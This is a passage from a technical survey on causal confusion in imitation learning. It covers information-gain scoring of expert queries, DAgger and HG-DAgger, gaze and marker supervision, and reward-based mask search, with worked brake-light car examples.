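The first term is large when the answer is hard to predict overall. Subtracting the second removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the engineer knew the right explanation. The gain is therefore high when each rival explanation predicts one answer with high probability, but the predicted answers differ.

De Haan and colleagues choose expert questions with a disagreement score, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each masked policy from the average policy π_mix. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Written out, with sums over the possible actions a, the score is

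E_G[KL(π_G ‖ π_mix)] = E_G[Σ π_G(a) log₂ π_G(a)] − E_G[Σ π_G(a) log₂ π_mix(a)]

The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the policies. In the second, averaging π_G(a) over the masks gives π_mix(a), so what remains is the entropy of π_mix. Hence

E_G[KL(π_G ‖ π_mix)] = H(π_mix) − E_G[H(π_G)]

This is the expected information gain, provided that all masks are equally probable and that the expert's answer follows one of the candidate policies.

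### The brake-light car in bits

Take two rivals with equal probability, "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on", and suppose that the expert departs from the true rule 5 per cent of the time. If a pedestrian is present and the light is on, both rivals predict braking with probability 0.95. So does their average, and the gain is zero. If the light is on and the road is clear, one predicts braking with probability 0.05 and the other with 0.95. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.29 bits:

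gain = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

The table below also includes two other lists of rivals. One adds "brake when both are present", again with equal probabilities and a 5 per cent error rate. The other contains the four masks, each with the braking rates a model using it would learn from the 1,000 made-up frames.

| Road | Light | Share of frames | Two rivals | Three rivals | Four masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
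| Pedestrian | On | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Pedestrian | Off | 2% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Clear | On | 2% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Clear | Off | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The last column shows why the weights matter. A pedestrian with the light on scores 0.47 bits, although both serious rivals agree on that frame. The score comes mainly from the mask that hides everything, which predicts braking a fifth of the time for every frame. The recordings have already refuted that mask, so refuting it again adds no information. Weighting the masks by how well they fit the recordings would correct this. De Haan and colleagues tried training with such weights, but found that they helped only in the early stages on MountainCar and that the method became hard to train with more inputs.

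With two rivals, a single answer of "no brake" on a clear road with the light on raises the probability of the pedestrian rule from 0.5 to 0.95. A second one raises it to

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.997

With three rivals, the best second question depends on the first answer. Suppose the engineer first asks about a pedestrian with the light off. If the expert unexpectedly drives on, the probability of the pedestrian rule falls to about 3 per cent, and the other two rules are equally likely. Asking about a clear road with the light on is then expected to give 0.71 bits of information, compared with 0.09 for repeating the first question. Finding the best sequence of questions generally takes too much computation, so Houlsby and colleagues choose one question at a time, and cite results showing that this can come close to the best sequence.

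Another problem is that questions asked together can overlap. De Haan's method scores all the available states and sends the highest-scoring ones to the expert together. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), this amounts to adding up the individual scores, which ignores any overlap. For example, two frames with a clear road and the light on have a combined score of 1.43 bits, even though there is only 1 bit to learn. Their true joint gain is 0.88 bits if the expert's errors are independent. An engineer who sends the expert the top 20 frames from a video may therefore be asking the same question 20 times.

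Random labelling is far slower. Clear roads with the light on make up 2 per cent of frames, so an engineer who picks frames at random needs 50 labels on average to meet one. Lee and colleagues prove a more cautious bound. If N candidates have error rates that differ by at least Δ between the best and the second best, then

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The light rule is wrong in 4 per cent of ordinary frames. With two candidates, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.04, the formula gives about 5,500 labels. On a set of frames chosen so that the rivals always disagree, Δ is 1 if the expert makes no errors, and 9 labels are enough. In the test with digits and vehicles, one chosen label did pick the better head, while random selection needed about 32.

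Expected gain is an average, so a question can score well even if one of its likely answers would do little to separate the rival explanations. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) instead chooses experiments by the worst-case disagreement between rivals, which a trained critic detects. This may suit an engineer who must rule out one dangerous explanation, but choosing by the average wastes fewer trials when all mistakes are about equally serious.

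### How many experiments are needed

Researchers in causal discovery have studied a harder version of the problem, finding every arrow in the causal graph. In *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks*, Tong and Koller (2001) chose interventions by how much they expected each one to reduce uncertainty about the arrows. Murphy independently proposed a similar rule that year in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*, using the entropy of the whole graph.

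Murphy compared chosen interventions with random ones and with passive observation on networks of 5, 8 and 12 variables. Choosing interventions was the fastest way to find the structure of the two smaller networks. On the largest, it was no better than intervening at random, perhaps because the program had sampled too few of the possible graphs. On the 8-variable network, the passive learner was at first slightly better at predicting ordinary data, despite having the wrong structure. It was worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

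Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify all causal relations among N variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 are sufficient, rounded down when N is not a power of two.

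Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. To find out whether X causes Y, an experiment must randomise X and leave Y alone. Randomising half the variables tests every pair split between the two halves, in one direction. The next experiment randomises half of each half, and so on until every pair has been split. A final round of passive observation shows which pairs are directly connected. Eight variables need 4 experiments this way instead of 7, and 64 variables need 7 instead of 63. If each experiment can randomise at most 8 of the 64 variables, 19 experiments are needed.

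These counts assume no omitted common causes, no feedback loops, and unlimited data for each experiment. An "experiment" here is a choice of which variables to randomise, and it may require thousands of trials.

Finding the causes of one action is much easier than finding the whole causal graph. The inputs come before the action, so the direction of each arrow between an input and the action is known, and arrows between the inputs do not matter. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs by Murphy's count, but ten inputs allow only 1,024 masks. Under Eberhardt's assumptions, one experiment is enough if it randomises all the inputs independently and leaves the action to the expert, because this tests every input against the action at once.

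A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so telling apart 2³⁰ equally likely masks takes at least 30 answers on average, or about 42 if the expert is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Prior knowledge can reduce this number. If at most 3 of the 30 inputs are causes, only 4,526 masks remain, and the minimum falls to about 12 error-free answers. Real questions rarely split the remaining masks evenly, so the actual number will usually be higher.

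Randomising every input can also produce impossible situations, such as a car moving at speed while its wheels aren't turning. De Haan and colleagues avoid this by running the masked policies and choosing questions from the states those policies reach.

Intervening at all sometimes matters more than choosing which interventions to make. In a simulated task in *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026), 1,800 records from interventions were enough to recover the true graph in a test with three random seeds. With the same number of extra passive observations instead, the direction of 6 arrows remained undetermined. But targeting the interventions did not reduce the number of records needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn. Targeting should help most when informative cases are rare among many candidates, as in driving footage.

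Larger problems remain difficult. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that CBED, an earlier method based on expected information gain, was tested on at most 20 variables. ACE uses comparisons between possible interventions to train a language model to choose among them. Meaningful variable names help, because the model already favours plausible experiments before it is trained on the task. An engineer could use such a model to suggest candidate causes, although the paper reports that language models still struggle to plan long series of experiments.

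### Paying only for answers that would change the plan

Bits measure how much an engineer learns, including facts that make no difference to what the car should do. Lange and Kording argue that a causal model is useful to an agent only to the extent that it leads to useful actions. The value of information applies this idea to a single experiment: it is the expected result of the best plan chosen after seeing the experiment's answer, minus the expected result of the best plan chosen now.

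Suppose a car can edge into a gap or wait. In the recordings, other drivers slow down when a car edges forward. They may be reacting to it, or they may slow at that junction anyway, too late to make room. With made-up values, edging forward is worth 10 if drivers react and −50 if they do not, and waiting is worth 0. If the probability that they react is 0.9, then

edge forward: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

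find out first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

A perfect test is therefore worth 5. If the probability is 0.5, the car should wait unless it learns more, and a perfect test is worth 5 (0.5 × 10 − 0). The test has the same value in both cases, even though it provides 0.47 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second.

A test can also supply information and still be useless. If its result is right only 60 per cent of the time and the prior probability that drivers react is 0.9, a bad result lowers that probability to 0.86. Edging forward is still worth 1.4, so the car does the same thing whatever the result. Even a perfect test of whether drivers react to the car's indicator or to its movement would be useless if the plan always used both.

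The value of 5 applies to one merge. If a planner will face the same choice thousands of times, an experiment that takes substantial resources can be worth running even if it adds little value to each choice. It therefore makes sense to start with explanations that affect common or dangerous decisions.

Calculating the value of every question takes more work than calculating its information gain and requires knowing the losses in advance. Houlsby and colleagues compared both approaches on ordinary classification tasks. The best decision-based method needed a median of 1.4 more labels than their information-gain method to reach the same accuracy, even though it had access to the test inputs and took much longer to run. Information gain may therefore be the better choice when the goal is general accuracy.

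Several later methods measure information about something narrower than the whole model. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that information about a model's parameters can be a poor guide for prediction, because it doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive. *ActiveCQ* (2025) chooses data to estimate one causal quantity, and did better than Houlsby's score in simulations and on a partly simulated dataset. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) measures the expected gain in information about which choice is best and considers it alongside regret, the reward lost by choosing something worse. This last target suits a planner best. The question about indicators and movement would score zero by that measure, because its answer doesn't change the best plan.

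### When the scores mislead

Every score in this section assumes that the true explanation is on the list. Suppose the expert brakes at zebra crossings, but the engineer has listed only pedestrians and the dashboard light as possible causes. When asked about an empty crossing with the light on, the expert brakes, and the probability of the light rule rises to 0.95. The probabilities of the listed rules always add up to 1, so a wrong rule can look almost certain because the other wrong rule fits the data worse.

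Checking how well the best explanation predicts the answers can reveal that all the listed explanations are wrong. An explanation that should be right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 3 in a million chance of matching 12 or fewer of 20 answers. The engineer can also add a "none of these" explanation that predicts every yes-or-no answer with probability ½. If the best listed explanation matched only 12 of the 20 answers, those answers would be about 45,000 times as probable under "none of these". Some randomly chosen questions are also useful, because questions chosen to separate the listed explanations may never cover a situation in which all of them are wrong.

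Overconfident models distort the scores in two ways. If all the networks in an ensemble confidently make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, and the method will not ask the question that would reveal the mistake. If each rival predicts its answer with probability 0.999 when the expert errs 5 per cent of the time, one answer appears to decide between the rivals with a 1-in-1,000 chance of error, when the true chance is 1 in 20. Estimating the expert's error rate by repeating questions, instead of taking it from the networks' confidence, corrects the second problem but not the first.

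Finally, a simpler score can fail to separate noise from uncertainty about the cause. At an amber light, a driver may brake half the time for no recorded reason. If every rival explanation predicts braking with a probability of 50 per cent, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but its information gain is zero. A method that queries the cases where the average prediction is most uncertain will keep choosing amber lights. Choosing cases where the rivals' votes are split has a similar problem, because rivals that predict braking with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 vote on opposite sides, although an answer would supply only 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues found that both methods did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. Their own method avoided the block because its score subtracts the noise that each rival already predicts.

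## Asking the expert

After the engineer ranks the possible questions, the expert answers them. De Haan and colleagues use the answers only to choose between explanations, which takes few questions. Other methods retrain the policy on the answers, or record what the expert looks at or points to instead of asking questions.

### Choosing a mask with a few answers

De Haan and colleagues start with the network described in the previous section, which can imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. Their procedure has six steps:

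1. Draw a mask at random, let the policy with that mask act for a whole run, and save the states it reaches. Repeat with other masks.
2. Give each saved state its disagreement score.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Draw a mask and compute its average error on the expert's answers.
5. Refit the input weights as described earlier, counting a low error as a high score, and repeat from step 4.
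6. After a fixed number of rounds, return the most probable mask.

The published listing fits the weights to the error, which would favour the worst masks, so step 5 reverses the sign.

The first step is needed because the expert's recordings contain few states in which the candidates disagree. A policy that follows the dashboard light soon reaches such states, for example by driving towards a pedestrian while the light is off. Steps 4 and 5 take none of the expert's time, since any number of masks can be scored with the same answers.

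Suppose the brake-light recordings contain only the 960 frames in which the light is on when there is a pedestrian and off when the road is clear. The engineer asks the expert about ten cases with a pedestrian and the light off, and the expert brakes each time. The engineer then asks about ten more with a clear road and the light on, and the expert keeps driving.

| Inputs the policy may use | Predicted braking: pedestrian, light off | Predicted braking: clear road, light on | Average squared error |
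|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first three rows follow from the frame counts. The last row is a guess, because the recordings do not determine what a network does when its inputs conflict. Regression gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.55 and the light a weight of −0.45, so the program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

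In the experiments, the method found the true causes on both MountainCar, which has 3 inputs and so 8 masks, and Hopper, which has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks. With the same small number of questions, it got a higher reward than DAgger, the standard method of querying an expert. However, the method closed only part of the gap between a policy misled by the previous action and one that didn't receive that action as an input. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer.

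On the Atari games, asking the expert did not help. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, though they did not test this explanation. In Pong, for example, a policy could match the expert in 99 per cent of frames and still lose every point because it errs in the 1 per cent when the ball arrives. A policy that moves the paddle differently only while the ball is far away would agree less and play better. Compressing the screen into a few numbers can't be the whole cause, because choosing masks by game score worked with the same compressed images.

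### Labelling every state the learner reaches

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the policy reaches, and the program retrains on all the data collected. At the end, the program keeps the policy that does best on validation data. Some versions let the expert's action control the system with probability β at each step, and lower β from round to round.

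Having the expert label the frames the car encounters while driving itself can remove causal confusion without anyone identifying the misleading input. A car that follows the dashboard light fails to brake when a pedestrian steps out, and the expert labels those frames "brake". Once the car does start braking, it continues after the pedestrian has gone, and the expert labels those frames "drive on". The car's mistakes therefore supply the two combinations missing from the recordings, "brake" with the light off and "drive on" with the light on, and the light soon becomes a poor predictor of the label.

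DAgger can only break correlations that the learner's actions affect. If a robot has always seen one task through camera A and another through camera B, its mistakes will not change which camera films which task, so someone has to deliberately record the missing combinations.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data in each round, one of the policies costs at most

uTε + a constant

more than the expert over T steps. Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose T is 1,000, ε is 0.001 and u is 3. The first term is then 3, while the corresponding bound for plain cloning, T²ε, is 1,000. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion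 to uT.

The guarantee also assumes that some policy in the chosen family fits the expert's answers well. If the expert reacts to something missing from the policy's input, ε stays high however many states the expert labels.

The main drawback is the number of answers the expert must give. According to de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match an imitator that was never given the previous action. Many of those answers repeat what the policy has already learned. But they also train the policy to act in unfamiliar states, whereas a mask can only select from what the network has learned. DAgger also works without separated inputs, so it may be the better choice for camera images when the expert is a program that can be queried freely.

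### How a question can change the answer

Unlike a program, a person may give different answers when driving than when looking at a saved frame. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback from the system they control. If DAgger never carries out the person's actions, the steering wheel has no effect. If it switches control back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and the person may start to overcorrect. The policy then learns those overcorrections.

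A still frame also leaves out what happened before it. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that human teachers act on memory as well as the present state, so they can label the same state differently. For example, a driver who has just seen a child run behind a van will slow down, but someone shown only the frame with the van may not. Answers to "what would you do here?" then show how people respond to photographs, and the engineer might wrongly reject the rule "slow down for hidden children".

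Even when experts have full control, the equipment can affect their demonstrations, for example by slowing down people who operate a robot arm remotely. When Guo and colleagues left this slow pace in their training labels instead of removing it, success in the thermal-pad task fell from 95.0 to 77.5 per cent.

An engineer can reduce these effects by showing the expert the seconds before the chosen moment, letting them take over in a simulator, and using their first second of driving as the answer. This takes longer than labelling a frame, which is another reason to ask only a few well-chosen questions.

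### Letting the expert take over

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, gives the human full control for a stretch of time. The policy drives until the human sees it entering a dangerous situation, takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program adds actions to the training data only while the human is in control. Kelly and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable where a human can't recognise danger and react quickly.

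The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All policies started with 10,000 labelled actions and received 2,000 more in each of five further rounds, except that HG-DAgger received fewer in its last round because the policy rarely needed help. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain behavioural cloning, measured by collisions and departures from the road. The researchers also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, where the human driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

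In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. With their settings, the human's action controlled the car in 85 per cent of time steps in the first round but only 44 per cent in the fifth. They suspect that the car's apparent lag in responding made the human's labels worse. The comparison with HG-DAgger can't confirm this, because HG-DAgger's labels also came from situations where the policy was failing, which may have made them more useful.

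Letting the human supervisor decide when to step in creates selection bias. Suppose a car passes parked vehicles 100 times. In 10 cases the supervisor sees someone about to step out, hidden from the car's camera, and takes over and brakes. In the other 90 the car rightly drives on, and the program records nothing. The new data contain ten examples of "parked vehicle, brake" and none of "parked vehicle, drive on", so training on them makes the car brake for parked vehicles. If the camera had shown the person, the selection would have changed only how often each situation appeared in the data, not the right action for each.

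Selection can also create a correlation. If a supervisor steps in only when the policy is wrong, either because it drives on when it should brake or because it brakes for no reason, then in every takeover the human does the opposite of what the policy proposed. A new model trained on these takeovers with the proposal as an input could learn to reverse it, which would be wrong whenever the policy was right. This is another reason, besides the theorem described earlier, to keep the base model's action out of a correction module's inputs.

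Takeovers also don't show when a policy does the right thing for the wrong reason. If a robot finds a cup by going to the bowl that always stands beside it, the supervisor has no reason to take over until someone moves the bowl. The engineer should therefore set up cases where the possible explanations predict different actions, rather than wait for them to occur.

Guo and colleagues partly correct for the missing examples. When nobody intervenes, they treat the correction module's current output as the right answer, with a lower weight, and they draw half of every training batch from such steps. This works when the supervisor holds back because the output is acceptable, but it also marks as correct any mistake that the supervisor overlooked.

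Human takeovers can help a model without any retraining. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, chose target positions for a simulated robot, and a program added the start and end positions of each takeover to the model's next prompt. Success at putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8 to 99.6 per cent. Two or three takeovers at the same point were often enough to stop that type of failure, although two positions do not show why the human stepped in.

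### Finding a cause that is missing from the model

All these methods can fail if the expert acts on something not among the recorded inputs. In *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, Unhelkar and Shah (2018) first look for signs of such a hidden feature and then ask about it.

One example is a railway line with five stations, A to E. The recordings show where a passenger is and which train the passenger takes, but not the destination. Journeys in both directions from the same station suggest that something unrecorded affects the choice of train. A statistical model divides the journeys into segments and groups those with similar behaviour, without fixing the number of groups, or hidden states, in advance. If one group explains all the segments, there is no sign of a hidden feature. If the model needs several groups, some unrecorded feature probably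 affects the decisions.

The journeys may still not show how that feature works. Suppose Alice and Bob both travel from E to A through C. Alice is going to work at A. Bob is going to the centre, at C, and then to A. Their recorded journeys are identical, but only Bob's goal changes at C. More journeys of the same kind would not distinguish between the two explanations.

The program therefore asks yes-or-no questions of the form "can the hidden state change when you take this action here?" It might ask a passenger, "might your goal change when you travel on from C?" The questions mention only recorded places and actions, because the program's labels for the hidden states mean nothing to the passenger. The program picks the question with the largest expected information gain about its 20 candidate models. If an answer rules out every candidate, it generates new ones that fit the answers so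 far.

In ten simulated trials with the true model among the candidates, this took 1.7 questions on average, compared with 3.0 for random questions. Unhelkar and Shah also ran a harder test, in which the true model might not be among the candidates, and allowed four questions. The chosen model was wrong for an average of 1.6 combinations of place and action, compared with 4.7 without questions. For a simulated factory robot, the averages were 4.1 with questions and 7.1 without.

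The simulated passengers always knew when their goals could change. Real people may be less sure, particularly about habits. The method finds a feature without identifying it, so an engineer still has to work out what the feature is and how to measure it. The method also cannot distinguish between two hidden states that lead to the same behaviour.

### Interrogating a program

When the expert is a program, the engineer can ask much more. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give the example of a delivery robot that has only ever carried blue crates. A model trained on its records might include a rule that the robot can only carry blue crates. Their method chooses a starting state, places the robot in that state in a simulator, and gives it a short plan to carry out. The robot reports how many steps it completed and the state it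 ended in. Starting it with a red crate shows whether colour matters.

Varying the starting state reveals each action's preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and carrying out the action reveals its effects. Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model is sound, meaning that every causal relation in it is also in the robot's true model, so it cannot include a false precondition such as "must be blue". They also prove that the model is complete, meaning that it leaves out none of the true relations.

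The proof assumes that the robot's behaviour does not change during questioning, that the state is fully observable, and that each action always has the same result in the same state. The user must also supply a vocabulary that can describe everything relevant. If crate weight matters and the vocabulary has no word for it, the guarantee no longer applies.

The method was tested on standard planning problems. In the table, conditions are facts that might be preconditions or effects of an action.

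| Problem | Possible conditions | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

A robot that could report which precondition had failed would need to answer only two queries per action, or 20 in total for Freecell. But this moves the work to the robot, which may have to search through all its possible states to find the answer.

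Few human experts would answer 535 questions, and none behaves identically every time. The method therefore suits planning programs that have discrete actions and a simulator. A neural network that steers continuously from noisy images would violate at least two of the method's assumptions, although an engineer could still choose starting states to look for counterexamples.

### Recording where the expert looks

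Tracking a person's gaze provides information without the need to ask questions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. On each frame, they drew a bright spot where the person was looking and added fainter, wider spots for where the person looked in nearby earlier and later frames. This made objects that held the person's gaze stand out more than places the eyes only passed over.

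They then trained the policy to minimise

error in the action + λ × difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map

The activity map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response in the network's last image-processing layer. The constant λ sets how much weight the gaze gets. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

On ordinary versions of 15 games, using gaze data raised scores by an average of 13.0 per cent over plain behavioural cloning. When the previous action was drawn on the screen, the gain was 27.1 per cent. Part of the benefit therefore does not depend on the drawn action. The table shows how much of the lost score gaze data recovered in four of the games.

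| Game | Plain cloning, ordinary screen | Plain cloning, previous action shown | With gaze, previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 568 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

In the driving tests, gaze data improved the score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Gaze data can be expensive to collect, but in two Atari games the method still did reasonably well when only a fifth of the data included gaze.

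The argument for the method assumes that changing a nuisance variable does not change where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since even an expert may get distracted. A small digit on the screen is an easy test because players have little reason to watch it, whereas a dashboard light that comes on in front of a driver may well attract a glance. Drivers can also react to things at the edge of their vision without looking at them.

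Gaze shows where the relevant information is, but not which property of an object matters. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues say, it does not address the copycat problem, because the objects a driver watches can also reveal the driver's last action.

### Marking up demonstrations

An expert can also point out the causes deliberately. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher sticks small printed markers on some of the objects that matter and names others aloud while demonstrating, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the named objects and blacks out the rest of each image. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation has to match the positions of the markers. A second network then learns to extract the same features from unmasked images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

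In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block. All the training blocks were on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the method almost always succeeded with blocks in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each taught for five minutes using markers and speech, and for five minutes without them. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra information and 11 without. When trained on samples of the demonstrations that took equal teaching time, the robot succeeded in over 77 per cent of tests with the extra information and about 40 per cent without it. Eight of the ten people had used robots before, so complete beginners might do less well.

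The user study doesn't show how much of this gain came from removing causal confusion. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot trained without markers failed to pick it up in 48 per cent of tests, compared with 15 per cent for the robot trained with them. Exact marker positions probably helped the second robot grasp more precisely, whether or not the surrounding objects had misled the first.

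Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one. Forgetting is probably more harmful, because blacking out a true cause removes it from training altogether, while an extra object leaves a possible nuisance variable in the image that further data can still rule out. Omissions matter less with gaze, because the policy can still use a region the expert ignored if that reduces the error in its actions enough. Boxes around objects are also coarse, since a box around a bowl includes whatever is in the bowl.

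Before training, an engineer can check for missing causes by asking the expert to do the task using only the masked images. If the expert hesitates or makes mistakes, the masks have probably removed something important. Success does not prove that everything left in the images matters, so the engineer can keep the remaining objects in the hypothesis set and use the expert's time for questions that help tell which of them influence the expert's actions.

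## Acting in the environment to break correlations

Asking the expert questions did not help de Haan and colleagues on the Atari games, and sometimes no expert can be asked. For example, an engineer cannot put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a partly trained policy gets into. The learner can instead act and use the results as evidence. Its actions break a misleading correlation only if they lead to situations where the cause occurs without its correlate, or the correlate without the cause, and ordinary trial and error may rarely reach them.

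### Scoring candidate policies by their reward

Policy execution is De Haan and colleagues' second way of collecting data. Like questioning the expert, it starts with the network that can imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs.

1. Draw a mask. At first, all masks are equally likely.
2. Let the policy with that mask act for a whole episode, and record the total reward.
3. Refit the input weights by regressing all the rewards so far on the masks that earned them.
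4. Convert the weights into new probabilities for the masks, and repeat from step 1.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, return the most probable mask.

The method needs only the total reward for each episode, not a reward at every step. Suppose that after a few runs of the brake-light car, the weights are 0.6 for the pedestrian and −0.4 for the light, and the constant τ is 0.2. The next mask will include the pedestrian with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.95 and the light with probability 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12, so the next run uses "pedestrian only" with probability 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84. A smaller τ makes the search settle sooner, but it also makes a few lucky runs more likely to decide the outcome.

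The search can be short because every run provides evidence about every input, but it works less well when inputs are useful only together. If a robot falls over immediately unless it has four particular inputs, a random mask includes all four in only one run out of 16 on average. In the other 15 runs, a nuisance variable makes little difference to the reward, so the search takes longer to detect it.

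On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes. After tens of episodes, its reward approached that of a policy that had never received the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also lets the policy act during training, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The comparison is a little unfair to GAIL because it never receives the task's reward.

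On the Atari games, the right baseline is a policy that also used compressed images, without the previous action drawn on them. Policy execution matched this baseline in Pong and UpNDown. In Enduro, it improved on the confused policy but did not reach the baseline. GAIL did no better than chance in any of the three games.

Whether a method that uses reward still counts as imitation is debatable. The reward only chooses between policies that learned their actions from the demonstrations, and a choice among Hopper's 16,384 masks carries at most 14 bits of information, far too little to teach a robot to hop. But engineers often turn to imitation because they can't write down a reward. The search also returns the mask that earns the most reward, which may not be the expert's. If the expert slows down for cyclists but the reward counts only journey time, the search will favour masks that hide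 cyclists from the policy.

De Haan and colleagues argue that rewards contain information about what an optimal expert would do. This assumes the expert was pursuing the same reward, which was true in their experiments because the experts were programs trained to maximise it. They also show that the search is a small reinforcement-learning problem with one decision, which mask to use. The policy is therefore probably best described as learning which actions to take by imitation and which inputs to use by reinforcement.

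### Rewarding an agent for finding errors in its model

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) trains an agent to look for situations that the current model predicts badly, because the goal is a correct model of the environment rather than a good policy. In the paper's example, someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise learns to predict the sunrise from the rooster. Moving somewhere without roosters would reveal the mistake, but a person has little reason to move unless they are testing the idea.

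They define the correct causal graph by how well it survives such tests. Let L_π(G) be the average squared error of a model with graph G on data collected by policy π. The correct graph is

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Under this minimax definition, the chosen graph is the one with the smallest worst-case prediction error across policies.

A small example shows why the choice of policy matters. An agent can reach a reward by a short route or a long one, and a model must predict the reward from two features. The first feature is 1 just before the reward on either route, except that noise turns it into 0 with probability p. The second feature has no noise, and just before the reward it is 1 on the short route and 0 on the long one. Let q be the share of rewards the agent reaches by the long route.

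Suppose first that the model can use only one feature. The noisy feature misses a share p of the rewards and the spurious one misses a share q, so the model with the lowest error uses the spurious feature unless q exceeds p. Under the minimax definition, the noisy feature is always better, because its error is p on both routes, while the spurious feature is wrong every time on the long route.

The long route passes through n intermediate states, and the agent has two actions. A wrong action sends it back to the start, so an agent that acts at random reaches about one in every 2ⁿ + 1 rewards by the long route. If p is 0.1, random actions expose the spurious feature often enough only when n is 3 or less. With n = 10, the share of rewards reached by the long route, q, is about one in 1,000, and collecting more random data does not change it. An agent that takes the long route every time raises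 q to 1.

A linear model that may use both features changes gradually instead of switching. Volodin and colleagues minimise its expected error and get a weight on the noisy feature of

w₁ = q / (p + q − pq)

and the same calculation gives w₂ = 1 − (1 − p)w₁ for the spurious one. With p = 0.1, the weights are:

| Share of rewards by the long route (q) | Weight on the noisy feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
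|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the point where a one-feature model would switch features, the linear model still gives both features equal weight. Visits to the revealing state therefore have to be common compared with the noise. The weight on the spurious feature also never quite reaches zero, because on the short route that feature helps correct the noise in the other feature. When w₁ is 1, the worst-case error is p for any weight on the spurious feature between 0 and 2p, so even the minimax definition doesn't rule out a small weight.

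### When random actions are enough

Volodin and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, an agent can identify the correct graph by acting at random. The proof assumes that one graph predicts perfectly under every policy, that every other graph makes errors under some policy, and that the learner always finds the model with the lowest error.

The proof uses the fact that a random agent will sometimes act exactly as any given policy would. The agent's average error is therefore a weighted sum of the errors under all those policies. No error can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every error is zero, which only the correct graph achieves.

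This argument fails when there is noise. If p is 0 in the two-route example, a single trip along the long route rules out the spurious feature, because a perfect alternative exists. If p is above 0, no model is perfect, and the model with the lowest average error may be badly wrong in a state the agent rarely visits. Volodin and colleagues add that, even without noise, random exploration may take too long to be practical. They also expect directed experiments to be more useful for complex models, whose training may not find the lowest error.

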